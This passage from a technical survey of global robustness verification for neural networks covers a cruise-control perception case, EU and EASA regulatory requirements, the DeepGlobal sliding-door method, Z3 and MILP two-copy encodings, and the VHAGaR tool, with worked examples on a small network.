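- The disturbance changes each pixel value by at most 2/255, and the images stay within fixed lower and upper limits for each pixel. This covers slight sensor noise. It does not cover glare, a dirty lens or a sticker on the car in front.
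- The car measures its own speed without error, and the car in front keeps to its range of speeds.
- A linear model describes the car's motion, apart from small errors of up to 0.0005 in distance and 0.00003 in speed per step. Wang and colleagues took these limits from simulations.

The first of these seems the most serious for applying the method to a real car. The rigorous part of the argument covers less than half of the total error, and the rest is estimated with the kind of testing that a global proof is supposed to improve on.

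Wang and colleagues also attacked the network in more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving. They used the fast gradient sign method, which uses a single gradient calculation to change every pixel in the direction that most increases the error. With pixel changes of 2/255, the distance error never left the tolerated range. At 5/255 it sometimes did, though the car remained safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

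These results agree with the proof but add little to it at 2/255, because the attack is weak and a stronger one might produce larger errors. They are more informative about behavior outside the guarantee. The car did not become unsafe as soon as the error passed 0.14, which is expected because the tolerance covers the worst possible sequence of errors. Disturbances a few times larger than the certified one were enough to cause failures.

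Adding two worst cases can also be too pessimistic. The network may be least accurate on one image and most sensitive on another, and both may occur at distances where the car has plenty of room. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, warn that fixed limits on perception error can make the final safety guarantee drastically conservative. They let the limit vary with the state of the system and obtained tighter guarantees for a standard control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Their limits come from conformal prediction, a statistical method, so unlike the bound of 0.0568 they do not hold for every possible input. A global verifier could similarly group the images by distance and compute a separate bound for each group, provided that it also covers pairs of images from different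 groups.

### A robust network can still be wrong

The most common objection to robustness proofs is that a network can be robust without being correct, as the earlier example of a controller with a constant output showed. In the cruise control study, a network that always estimates a distance of 1.2 is just as robust, but its ordinary error reaches 0.7 at either end of the safe range, five times what the controller can tolerate.

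ACAS Xu is a less artificial example of the same problem. Its failures occurred with perfect sensors, so no disturbance of the inputs caused them. If a network recommends the wrong turn throughout some region, a robustness proof only confirms that slight shifts in the sensor readings won't change that recommendation. Athavale and colleagues proved one of the ACAS Xu networks robust within a narrow box of inputs, but such a proof cannot rule out a collision.

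This objection is right, but it shows only that robustness is not a sufficient criterion on its own. In the cruise control example, a network with no ordinary error would still fail the check if a disturbance could change its output by 0.15. The safety argument needs limits on both the ordinary error and the change a disturbance can cause, and testing on clean images can only estimate the ordinary error.

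Because the limit applies to the sum of the two errors, a network that is slightly less accurate but much less sensitive may pass where a more accurate one fails. This matters because training a network to resist disturbances often makes it somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. If the controller's tolerance is known, engineers can judge whether such training is worthwhile by adding the two errors and comparing the total with the limit.

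Correctness is also much harder to specify than robustness. Robustness can be fully specified mathematically by requiring that nearby inputs give similar outputs, but specifying that a distance estimate is correct requires a formula that links every possible image to a true distance. ACAS Xu is unusual in having a table to compare against, and even then the backward search had to start from collisions and a model of how aircraft move. Robustness is one of the few properties that a verifier can check without such a model, which partly explains why researchers prove it so often.

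### What rules and standards require

No current rule or standard for these devices appears to require a global robustness proof for approval. The relevant texts cover robustness as one topic among several and mostly leave the method to the developer.

The broadest requirement in European law is Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and lists inputs designed to make a model err among the threats providers must address. It sets no value for ε or δ and does not mention formal proof. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Amendments have moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according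 to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Aviation is regulated separately. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the detailed rules. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal is a generic framework and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation.

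EASA (2026) described the state of this work in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. In the paper, EASA lists robustness testing under AI assurance, alongside requirements, data quality, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified that the model generalises and is robust, and whether their evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions. A global proof would be strong evidence for part of this, but EASA does not prescribe one in the paper. The assurance effort is meant to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

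EASA also classifies systems by the role of the human. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. According to Aviación al Día, the first proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2. An aircraft that makes avoidance turns without pilot involvement would belong to Level 3, where the case for a guarantee over all inputs is strongest and the rules are least developed.

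Industry bodies supply the more technical documents. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been jointly developing a process standard for aeronautical products that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). Process standards usually set out what developers must plan, check and record, but leave the choice of technique open. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, and it expects developers to build a safety argument from several kinds of evidence. The cruise control calculation could serve as the part of this argument that deals with disturbed camera images.

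ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to the subject because it describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps developers choose a property, define the domain over which it should hold and apply a suitable method. The standard is voluntary, and developers decide how large the domain is. A proof around a few hundred inputs and a proof over the entire input space can both count as formal verification, so readers of a conformity claim still have to ask which one the developer carried out.

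## DeepGlobal: a network built so that its decision regions can be listed

A ReLU network usually has far too many activation patterns for a verifier to check one at a time. Most methods keep the network unchanged and try to avoid listing every pattern. DeepGlobal, which Sun and colleagues developed at Peking University, replaces the network with one that has few enough activation patterns for a program to list them all.

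*Global Robustness Verification Networks*, the 2020 preprint, describes a pipeline with four steps:

1. Train a network with a new activation function.
2. For each activation pattern and each class, work backwards from the output to find the inputs that have this pattern and receive this class.
3. Link neighbouring regions of the same class in a graph.
4. Search the graph for regions whose size or shape suggests that they contain adversarial examples.

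Zhang and colleagues later rewrote the search to run on Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers can be satisfied).

### Sliding doors in place of ReLUs

The new function, sliding door activation, works on the neurons of each layer in equal-sized groups, taken in a fixed order. For each input, the network finds the first group whose values are all positive, called the active door, and multiplies its values by a constant α greater than 1. It also finds the first group whose values are all negative, called the inactive door, and sets its values to zero. Every other group passes through unchanged, even if its values are also all positive or all negative.

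With four groups of two neurons and α = 2, a layer might change as follows:

before: (3, −1), (2, 1), (−1, −4), (5, 2)

after: (3, −1), (4, 2), (0, 0), (5, 2)

The group (2, 1) is the active door and (−1, −4) is the inactive door. The group (5, 2) is also all positive, but it comes later and keeps its values. The doors may be different groups for another input, which is where the name comes from.

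The doors are the only source of nonlinearity. If a layer has neither door for some input, it passes on its weighted sums unchanged, and the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions. This could happen often. If each neuron's sign were an independent coin flip, all four neurons in a group would be positive one time in 16, and a layer with 16 such groups would have no active door about 36% of the time.

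The preprint therefore adds a penalty to the training loss. When a layer has no active door, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the negative entries in the group with the most positive neurons. When a layer has no inactive door, it is the sum of the positive entries in the group with the most negative neurons. A constant λ weights these sums. For example, the group (3, 1, −0.2, 2) adds 0.2λ to the loss when the active door is missing, so training tends to push the −0.2 above zero.

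### How many patterns remain

An activation pattern now specifies only which group is the active door and which is the inactive door in each layer. A layer with m groups has m(m − 1) patterns with both doors, 2m with only one and a single pattern with neither, which makes

m(m − 1) + 2m + 1 = m² + m + 1

In the preprint, the smallest network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 16 groups of four neurons in its first hidden layer and 12 groups of two in its second. These layers have 273 and 157 patterns, so the whole network has at most 273 × 157 = 42,861 patterns. A ReLU network with the same number of neurons, 88, has up to 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

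This comparison somewhat overstates the practical gain, because many ReLU patterns never occur and modern verifiers rule out large numbers of them at once. But a list of 42,861 cases is short enough to go through in full, whatever the weights are.

The advantage shrinks with depth because the pattern counts of the layers multiply. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A sliding door network of that shape with groups of two would have 25 groups and 651 patterns per layer, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ patterns in total. Listing them at a million per second would take more than 2,400 years. Groups of ten would reduce the total to about 890 million, but ten neurons rarely all have the same sign, which might leave many layers with no doors. The number of patterns is polynomial in the width of the layers only if the number of layers is fixed.

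### Working back from a class to its inputs

The second step, which the preprint calls rule-based back-propagation, starts from the condition that one class has a higher score than every other class. For ten classes, this gives nine inequalities. The step is unrelated to the back-propagation that computes gradients during training.

Once the pattern is fixed, each neuron in the last hidden layer equals α, 0 or 1 times a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Substituting these sums turns the nine inequalities into inequalities in the previous layer's values. The pattern also requires every neuron in the active door to be positive and every neuron in the inactive door to be negative. The program repeats this until only input variables remain. For the network with 88 neurons, a pattern with both doors in both layers gives 9 + 4 + 8 = 21 linear inequalities in the pixel values.

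We can follow the procedure on the small example network. Its two hidden neurons have the weighted sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Let them form a single group, with α = 2. There are three patterns, but x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the inactive door never occurs. For the class "high", which requires an output above 1, the other two patterns give:

- Active door: both sums are positive, so x₁ > x₂. The output is 2(x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) = 4x₁, and the class is "high" if x₁ > 0.25.
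- No door: the sums pass unchanged, the output is 2x₁, and the class is "high" if x₁ > 0.5.

The result for "no door" also needs the condition x₁ ≤ x₂, because it applies only where the group is not all positive. The preprint calls such a condition an implicit rule, which ensures that no other group should have been a door. Explicit rules come from the substitution and the signs of the chosen doors. Without the implicit rule, (0.4, 0.2) would be put in the class "low", since 2 × 0.4 is below 1, but the network outputs 1.6 there and predicts "high".

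Implicit rules are harder to handle because they are either-or statements. A group fails to be all positive if at least one of its neurons is not positive, so the inputs with a given pattern can form separate pieces. For example, if a group consists of two neurons with opposite signs, either one may be negative, which can give two regions with the same pattern on opposite sides of the input space.

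### The output can jump

In the small network, the formulas 4x₁ and 2x₁ give different values along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The input (0.5, 0.49) gives 2, and raising x₂ by 0.02, to (0.5, 0.51), halves the output to 1.

A ReLU network's output never jumps, because a ReLU switches off exactly when its value reaches zero. A sliding door affects a whole group as soon as one of the group's neurons changes sign, when the others may be far from zero. If an earlier group becomes all positive, the door also moves to it from the later group, so both groups jump at once.

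This seriously affects some of the robustness definitions. With ReLU, the largest output change in the small network is 2ε, or 0.2 for ε = 0.1. With the sliding door, it is 2 + 2ε, or 2.2. For example, the input (1, 0.95) gives 4 and (0.9, 0.95) gives 1.8. The bound never falls below 2, however small ε is, so the function has no Lipschitz constant. A controller with a numerical output could hardly use such a network, because two almost identical sensor readings could produce very different commands.

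Training might produce weights that cancel some of the jumps, but the penalty does not encourage this. The preprint does not discuss jumps as a robustness problem, though its main proof treats values as continuous up to the layer where a door changes and allows them to jump in later layers.

### Searching the graph of regions

In the preprint, each class has a graph with one vertex per region and an edge between regions that touch. A theorem shows that if the patterns are numbered in order of their doors, any two neighbouring regions share a boundary that comes from an explicit rule of the lower-numbered region. The program can therefore ignore the either-or conditions when it looks for neighbours. In the small network, for example, the diagonal is an explicit boundary of the active-door region but only an implicit boundary of the region without a door.

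Once the graph is complete, the program looks for the two warning signs described earlier, which are small isolated regions and protruding regions. It measures distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, so the balls that define both signs are cubes.

The backward mapping is exact, but the steps that follow it rely on random sampling:

- To find neighbours, the program picks random points on each boundary, runs the network on inputs very close to them and records their activation patterns. It can miss two regions that meet only along a small face, so a connected area may look isolated.
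- To measure a region, it derives a rough box from the inequalities and draws random points in the box. The average of the points that fall in the region gives the centre, and the farthest of them gives the radius. The true radius around that centre is at least as large, so the region may look smaller than it is.
- To find a region's volume, it multiplies the volume of the box by the share of points that fall in the region. It uses a similar share to decide whether a region protrudes.

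Some of these errors only cause false alarms. A more serious error occurs when no sample falls in a region, because the program then has no estimate of its centre or size. This is most likely for small or thin regions, which the search is meant to find. If a region is a cube half as wide as its box in every dimension, the chance that a sample hits it is 1 in 65,536 with 16 inputs and about 10⁻²³⁶ with 784. A verdict that a network has no suspicious regions is therefore an estimate, although the preprint presents the method as formal verification.

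A suitable threshold for protruding regions also depends on the number of inputs. A right-angled triangle with two equal sides parallel to the axes fills 28% of the square around its centre. The corresponding shape in three dimensions, a corner cut off a cube, fills only 5%. The preprint's threshold of 20% would therefore mark the cube corner as suspicious but not the triangle, although they are the same kind of shape. With 784 inputs, even ordinary regions could fail the test unless the user adjusts the threshold.

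### Accuracy on MNIST

The preprint compares each of four trained sliding door networks with an ordinary network that has the same number of neurons. All four use α = 2. The last column shows how often a layer had both doors during evaluation. The numbers of neurons and patterns follow from the group sizes.

| Groups per layer | Neurons | Possible patterns | Sliding door accuracy | Ordinary network | Both doors present |
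|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 12 | 88 | 42,861 | 95.08% | 97.80% | 81.64% |
| 24, 18 | 132 | 206,143 | 95.24% | 98.12% | 85.25% |
| 32, 24 | 176 | 635,257 | 95.32% | 98.21% | 93.49% |
| 40, 30 | 220 | 1,527,771 | 95.45% | 98.28% | 96.37% |

This drop in accuracy is just under three percentage points, which the preprint calls acceptable, but the number of errors more than doubles in every case. The smallest sliding door network misclassifies 4.92% of the images, compared with 2.20% for the ordinary network.

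Larger layers help little, raising accuracy by only 0.37 points from the smallest to the largest network while the number of possible patterns grows 36-fold. Missing doors do not seem to be the main cause of the accuracy gap either, since the largest network has both doors in 96% of cases and still trails by 2.83 points. The preprint gives a more likely explanation, which is that a network with fewer patterns can represent fewer functions.

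A less accurate network can be the better choice if it is much less sensitive to disturbances, as the cruise control example showed. But the preprint does not compare the robustness of sliding door networks and ReLU networks, and being easier to analyse does not make a sliding door network more robust.

### Tests of the region search

The preprint does not report a region search on any of the four networks in the table. Its adversarial examples come from a separate network trained on MNIST images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves 16 inputs instead of 784. This network has two hidden layers, each with 20 groups of three neurons, so it has at most 421² = 177,241 patterns.

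The search found inputs that the network classifies as a 2, although they resemble images that it correctly classifies as 0, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The input that resembles the 4, for instance, lies in a protruding region close to the region that contains the correctly classified 4. As far as sampling could tell, all the regions of class 2 formed a single connected area, with no isolated regions.

These examples show that the search can lead to real misclassifications, but they are weaker evidence about images of normal size. Each pixel in the reduced images covers the area of 49 original pixels, so people probably would not always agree on which digit such an image shows. An input only counts as adversarial if its true class is clear.

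The other test uses two-dimensional data, so anyone can check the result by eye on a plot of all the regions. One class occupies a large area at the top right and a small patch at the lower left, which the preprint treats as noise. The other class occupies the rest. The search found the unwanted regions in the trained network, and the preprint concludes that the network was not globally robust.

This is a reasonable check that the steps work together, but it is an easy case. A few hundred random points cover a two-dimensional box well, so the test reveals little about the weaknesses of sampling. The patch was also part of the training data, so someone had to decide that its labels were noise before counting it as an error, and they could not have determined that from the geometry alone.

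### From shapes to boundaries

Later versions of DeepGlobal focus less on the shapes of regions. In their 2021 conference version, Sun and colleagues generate all potential decision boundaries, select the real ones and use them to represent the adversarial dangerous regions.

The small network shows the difference between potential and real boundaries. In the pattern without a door, the output 2x₁ equals 1 along the whole line x₁ = 0.5, so the whole line is a potential boundary. But this pattern only occurs where x₁ ≤ x₂, so the line is a real boundary only where x₂ is at least 0.5. Where x₂ is lower, the door is active and the output stays at 2 as x₁ crosses 0.5.

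The framework does not ask users to specify the correct region for each class. Sun (2023), in *深度学习系统的覆盖测试与全局验证*, a doctoral thesis on testing and verifying deep learning systems, explains that if simple constraints could describe that region, nobody would need the network. The framework instead searches near the real boundaries for inputs that are not noise.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the conference version and the 2022 journal version by Sun and colleagues both search for such inputs by starting from any input that satisfies the inequalities of a dangerous region. They then use an autoencoder to move it towards a recognisable image without leaving the region. Zhang and colleagues object that some regions may contain no recognisable image and that the optimisation can take a very long time. They also found that the earlier versions lacked a formal specification, a significant gap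 in a method meant to provide proofs.

### The Z3 version

Zhang and colleagues make the condition on meaning part of the definition. Let f_k(y) be the score of class k for an input y. An input x lies in an adversarial dangerous region if there are an input y and two different classes i and j such that

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε,

f_i(y) = f_j(y) ≥ f_k(y) for every other class k, and

a human would assign y to class i.

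For a given pattern and pair of classes, Z3 searches for such a y that satisfies five sets of constraints:

- Input: every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
- Pattern: all neurons in the chosen active doors are positive, and all neurons in the chosen inactive doors are negative.
- Forward pass: the values in each layer are the weighted sums of the previous layer's values, multiplied by α in the active door, by 0 in the inactive door and by 1 elsewhere.
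- Boundary: classes i and j have equal scores, and no other class has a higher one.
- Meaning: y lies close to a typical image of class i.

The last set replaces human judgement with prototype images from an autoencoder, which compresses each image into 64 numbers, called its code. Zhang and colleagues average the codes of all training images in a class and decode the average to get the class's prototype. An input counts as meaningful for class i if no pixel differs from the prototype by more than a radius r, which is generally much larger than ε.

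Algorithm 1 takes one pair of classes and goes through the patterns in order, starting with the choices for the earliest layers. For each pattern, it gives Z3 the five sets of constraints and the condition that y does not fit any pattern already checked. If a solution exists, the algorithm saves it as a boundary sample. It then adds the pattern to the checked ones and moves to the next one.

The condition about earlier patterns replaces the implicit rules. In the small network, the algorithm checks the active door first. When it reaches the pattern without a door, it excludes all inputs where both sums are positive, which leaves x₁ ≤ x₂. Excluding earlier patterns makes each query more complicated. The five sets alone are linear constraints, which are comparatively easy to solve, but each excluded pattern adds an either-or condition. Near the end of the list, a query for the 88-neuron network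 would contain more than 40,000 of these conditions.

### What a Z3 answer proves

Unlike the sampling in the preprint, Z3 can prove that no solution exists. If it proves this for every pattern and every ordered pair of classes, then no meaningful input lies exactly where two classes tie for the highest score. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs. The order matters because "a 4 on the border with 9" and "a 9 on the border with 4" use different prototypes. A complete proof for the 88-neuron network could therefore require 90 × 42,861 queries, or almost 3.9 million.

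When solutions exist, the algorithm returns at most one for each pattern and pair. Dangerous regions surround every tie point, and there are usually infinitely many tie points, so the boundary samples it returns show that dangerous regions exist but do not map all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating enough samples to model the regions, but they give no rule for how many are enough.

The jumps cause a more basic problem, since a network can change its class without any tie. In the small network, the class changes along two vertical segments where the output equals 1, at x₁ = 0.25 below the diagonal and at x₁ = 0.5 above it. It also changes along the diagonal between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). The input (0.375, 0.37) gives 1.5 and is "high", while (0.375, 0.38) gives 0.75 and is "low". The output jumps over 1 without equalling it, so the boundary constraint has no solution there.

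For ε = 0.1, the middle of this diagonal segment lies outside every dangerous region because the nearest tie is 0.125 away, yet a change of 0.01 is enough to flip the class. The definition would miss such boundaries even if Z3 solved every query. It is unclear how many of them a trained network has, since neither the preprint nor Zhang and colleagues measured this.

The gap looks fixable. For each pair of neighbouring patterns, a solver could check whether the class differs across their shared boundary. The preprint's graph already records which regions are neighbours, but these checks would add many more queries.

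### How far the prototypes reach

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This is large for an adversarial change but too small to cover everything that people recognise as a given digit. Every pixel has to stay within 0.2 of the prototype, and moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can change some pixels by almost 1, so many ordinary handwritten digits fall outside the region.

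With one prototype per class, the search therefore covers ten boxes around ten artificial images. This is closer to local verification with an unusually large radius than to a search of the whole input space. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by grouping the images of each class into ten clusters and computing a prototype for each cluster, which can capture, for example, different ways of writing a 7. But a hundred boxes are still a small part of the space of readable digits, and a larger radius would also include images that people could not read.

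The experiments use MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. For each class, the researchers first looked for a boundary with the next class in numerical order. If Z3 found none within the time limit, they tried another class until they succeeded or ran out of classes. This method finds examples efficiently but does not fully search all 90 pairs.

Adversarial examples come from changing the boundary constraint so that class j scores slightly higher than class i instead of equal to it. The input then stays close to the prototype of class i but is classified as j. The published images include boundary samples and adversarial examples for all ten classes in both datasets. They show that the constraints can produce recognisable full-size inputs, which the preprint had not shown. The published results do not include a count of dangerous regions for either dataset or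 a proof that a network has none.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a larger α improves the network's performance. The drawback is that it makes the jumps larger. In the small network, the output jumps by 2(α − 1)x₁ on the diagonal, so raising α from 2 to 3 doubles every jump.

### Replacing an existing network

DeepGlobal cannot analyse a ReLU network that a manufacturer has already trained. Replacing the activation function while keeping the weights produces a different function. For example, below the diagonal, the small network outputs 4x₁ instead of 2x₁. The manufacturer has to train a sliding door network from scratch, accept its lower accuracy and repeat any tests carried out on the old network, because results about one network do not apply to the other.

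This may be acceptable for a new product with a simple classification task, and the preprint recommends the method for safety-critical tasks of that kind. Retraining would at least be possible for ACAS Xu, because the original table of scores supplies the training data. A company that buys a finished network without its training data cannot retrain it.

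## Two copies of the network in an exact solver

A manufacturer that wants to keep its trained ReLU network needs a method that works on the network as it is. The most direct method is self-composition, which combines two copies of the network, with different inputs, into a single larger problem. Software security researchers use the same idea to check, for example, whether a program's secret input can influence its public output.

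In the combined problem, every neuron has two variables, one for the run on x and one for the run on y. Both copies have the same weights and biases. Only the inputs are linked: each coordinate of x differs from the matching coordinate of y by at most ε. A solver can find the largest possible value of f(x) − f(y), which is the smallest δ for which the output-difference property holds. It can also fix δ and search for a pair of inputs that violates the property.

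Fukuda and colleagues observe that most verifiers for properties that compare several runs copy the network in this way. Many then approximate the computation inside the copies. The methods in this section keep every ReLU exact, and their running time comes from the search.

### Writing a ReLU with a binary variable

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with the extra requirement that some variables are whole numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Let ẑ be a neuron's input and z its output, and let l and u be lower and upper limits on ẑ over the domain, with l below 0 and u above it. A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on:

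z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ u · a

z ≤ ẑ − l · (1 − a)

If a = 1, z must be at least ẑ and at most ẑ, so z = ẑ. Since z cannot be negative, neither can ẑ. If a = 0, z must be 0, which is possible only if ẑ is not positive. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly.

In the small network, the second neuron's input is x₁ − x₂, with l = −1 and u = 1. At the input (0.5, 0.2), setting a = 0 would require z₂ to be both at most 0 and at least 0.3, so a must be 1 and z₂ must be 0.3. The first neuron is stable and needs no binary variable.

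The limits l and u must be valid, because if ẑ could exceed u for some input, the constraints would exclude that input and the solver might report an incorrect proof. Overly wide limits are safe but slow the search. Tjeng and colleagues introduced this version of the encoding in MIPVerify, a local robustness verifier that can compute l and u by minimising and maximising each ẑ over the layers before it.

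According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), MIPVerify is sound and complete, and its complexity is exponential in the number of unstable neurons. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses this approach, stating local robustness as a MILP whose optimal value is below 0 exactly when the network is robust at the given input. Self-composition uses the same constraints for each ReLU but needs two sets, one for each copy of the network.

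### The small network in four cases

Let a be the binary variable of the second neuron in the run on x, and b the one in the run on y. Once both are fixed, the remaining problem is purely linear. For ε = 0.1, the four combinations give:

| a | b | f(x) − f(y) | Maximum | Reached by x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2x₁ − 2y₁ | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2) |
| 1 | 0 | 2x₁ − y₁ − y₂ | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
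| 0 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − y₁ − y₂ | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.5) |

The maxima are easy to see when a and b are equal. For a = 1 and b = 0, y₂ is at least y₁, so the difference is at most 2x₁ − 2y₁, which is at most 0.2. For a = 0 and b = 1, y₁ is at least y₂, so the difference is at most (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂), which is also at most 0.2.

The solver therefore returns 0.2, the value we found by hand. Swapping x and y shows that f(y) − f(x) has the same maximum, so one maximisation is enough. A solver may well find a pair with a difference of 0.2 in the first case it tries, but it still has to prove that no other case allows a larger difference. On larger networks, this proof is often the slow part.

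### Why doubling the network squares the number of cases

A single copy with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. In the worst case, each can occur with any of the 2ⁿ combinations in the other copy, so the two copies together have 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ combinations. With 20 unstable neurons, adding the second copy raises the number from about a million to about 1.1 trillion. A program that checked a million combinations per second would need about one second for a single copy and almost 13 days for two.

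Many of these combinations cannot occur, because the two inputs are close together. In the small network, the second neuron's input changes by at most 0.2 between the runs. If that input is above 0.2 in one run, the neuron is also on in the other, so the two mixed cases are possible only in a narrow strip along the diagonal. The basic encoding does not include this restriction, so the solver has to derive it from the condition on the inputs, which becomes harder with every layer in between.

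### VHAGaR: the most confident prediction that can fail

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the two-copy encoding in VHAGaR to find the smallest safe margin for a class c. A margin is safe if no allowed perturbation changes the class of any input with at least that margin. This condition covers all inputs, but a MILP solver can only search for individual inputs and perturbations that satisfy its constraints. VHAGaR therefore looks for the highest margin at which a perturbation can still change the class. Every margin above that value is safe, so the smallest safe margin is higher only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

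For a chosen wrong class t, the solver maximises m under these constraints, where x′ is the perturbed version of x:

score_c(x) − score_k(x) ≥ m for every class k other than c

score_t(x′) − score_k(x′) > 0 for every class k other than t

To rule out every change of class, VHAGaR solves one such problem for each wrong class and takes the largest result. A ten-class classifier needs nine problems per class, or 90 for the whole network.

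For the class "high" in the small classifier, with ε = 0.1, the answer is the margin of 0.2 worked out earlier. The input (0.6, 0.2) has this margin, and changing it to (0.5, 0.2) lowers the output to the boundary.

VHAGaR supports seven kinds of perturbation, each with a range that the user sets:

| Perturbation | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | Each pixel value changes independently by up to ε |
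| Brightness | Every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount |
| Contrast | The same factor multiplies every pixel value |
| Occlusion | All pixels in a square turn black |
| Patch | Each pixel value in a square changes independently by up to ε |
| Translation | The whole image shifts by a whole number of pixels |
| Rotation | The whole image turns by a fixed angle |

For contrast, the pixel value and the factor are both unknown, so their product makes the constraint quadratic. The problem is then no longer strictly a MILP, but the solver accepts it. Rotation is more seriously restricted, as its calculations are so complicated that the implementation handles only one exact angle at a time. A proof for 10 degrees does not cover 9 degrees, so this version could not show that a classifier tolerates a slightly tilted camera.

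### Constraints between the two copies

VHAGaR shortens the search by adding constraints that relate a neuron's output z for x to its output z′ for x′. If z and z′ are equal for every input and every allowed perturbation, the neuron's two binary variables are also equal, so one is redundant. If z is always at least z′, the neuron cannot be off for x and on for x′, which rules out one of the four on/off combinations.

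The program finds these relations layer by layer:

1. It takes what the perturbation implies directly. An occlusion leaves most pixels unchanged and lowers the rest to 0.
2. It compares the limits of the two outputs. If the lowest possible value of z is above the highest possible value of z′, the order is clear.
3. It carries relations forward from the previous layer. A positive weight preserves an order between two inputs and a negative weight reverses it, so a neuron inherits an order if all its weighted inputs point the same way.
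4. If none of this settles the order, it may minimise or maximise z − z′ over the layers so far, and it stops as soon as the sign is certain.

If no neuron in a layer has such a relation, the program does not look any deeper.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with an image of 4 by 4 pixels in which the attacker blackens one corner. Three of the four neurons in the first hidden layer do not receive that pixel, so they have the same values in both copies, which removes three binary variables. A brightness change has a similar effect on our small network. It adds the same amount to x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so the second neuron is either on in both copies or off in both, and two of the four cases remain.

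All these relations hold for every pair the solver has to consider, so adding them cannot change the answer. The time they save depends on the perturbation. They can hardly help when every pixel changes independently by up to ε, which is the perturbation most other global verifiers study. In that case, x′ can be any image within ε of x, so swapping the two images gives another pair the solver has to consider. If a neuron's output in one run were never below its output in the other, the swap would show that the two outputs are always equal. The neuron would then have to give the same output for all images, as a neuron that is always off does.

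### An attack on images nobody has chosen

A MILP solver works faster if it starts with a good solution, because it can discard any group of cases that cannot do better. In this problem, a solution is an image with a high margin and a perturbation that changes its class. An ordinary adversarial attack starts from a given image and searches for the perturbation. Here the image is also unknown, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen designed a "hyper-adversarial attack", which adjusts the images as well as the perturbation.

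The attack starts with a dataset and an equal number of random inputs, sorts them by their margin for class c, and selects 10,000 at regular intervals. It then changes these images and their perturbations in small steps, following the gradient. Each step is meant to raise the image's own margin while moving the perturbed version into class t. These goals conflict, so the program keeps adjusting their relative weight. The best margin isn't known in advance, but the starting margins cover a wide range, so some images are likely to start near it. In a small worked example, six images start with margins from 1 to 6, and all end at 2, the correct answer.

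VHAGaR uses the highest margin among the successful images as a lower limit on m in the MILP. This limit is safe because an actual image and perturbation reach it. VHAGaR also records which neurons are on or off in more than 95% of the successful images and passes these states to the solver as suggested starting values. Unlike the lower limit, the suggestions do not exclude any cases, so a bad one slows the solver but cannot make the result wrong.

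### What VHAGaR returns when it runs out of time

During the search, the solver keeps two limits on the highest margin that can fail. The lower limit is the highest margin at which it has found a failure, and the upper limit is a value above which it has ruled out failures. The user can stop the search at any time and keep both limits. VHAGaR's main theorem is that the smallest safe margin always lies in the interval the tool returns. The two limits meet if the solver runs long enough, so VHAGaR is complete for the smallest safe margin, up to numerical precision.

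An unfinished run can therefore still be useful. On one MNIST network with pixel changes of up to 0.05 and a three-hour time limit, the lower and upper bounds on the smallest safe threshold averaged 23% and 44% of the highest margin the network can give a class. Predictions with margins above the upper bound are proven robust. A threshold below the lower bound is too low, because a known image with a higher margin fails. Whether a threshold between the bounds is safe remains unknown. A designer who only needs a safe threshold can use the upper bound, though it may leave more predictions without a guarantee than necessary.

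### Confidence in the Marabou solver

The other exact method checks only whether a violating pair exists. Such solver-based checks of ReLU networks go back to Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Its successor, Marabou, determines whether a set of linear constraints, ReLUs and maxima has a solution. Athavale and colleagues extended Marabou in 2024 to check their asymmetric confidence property, which requires every input with confidence above τ to keep its class.

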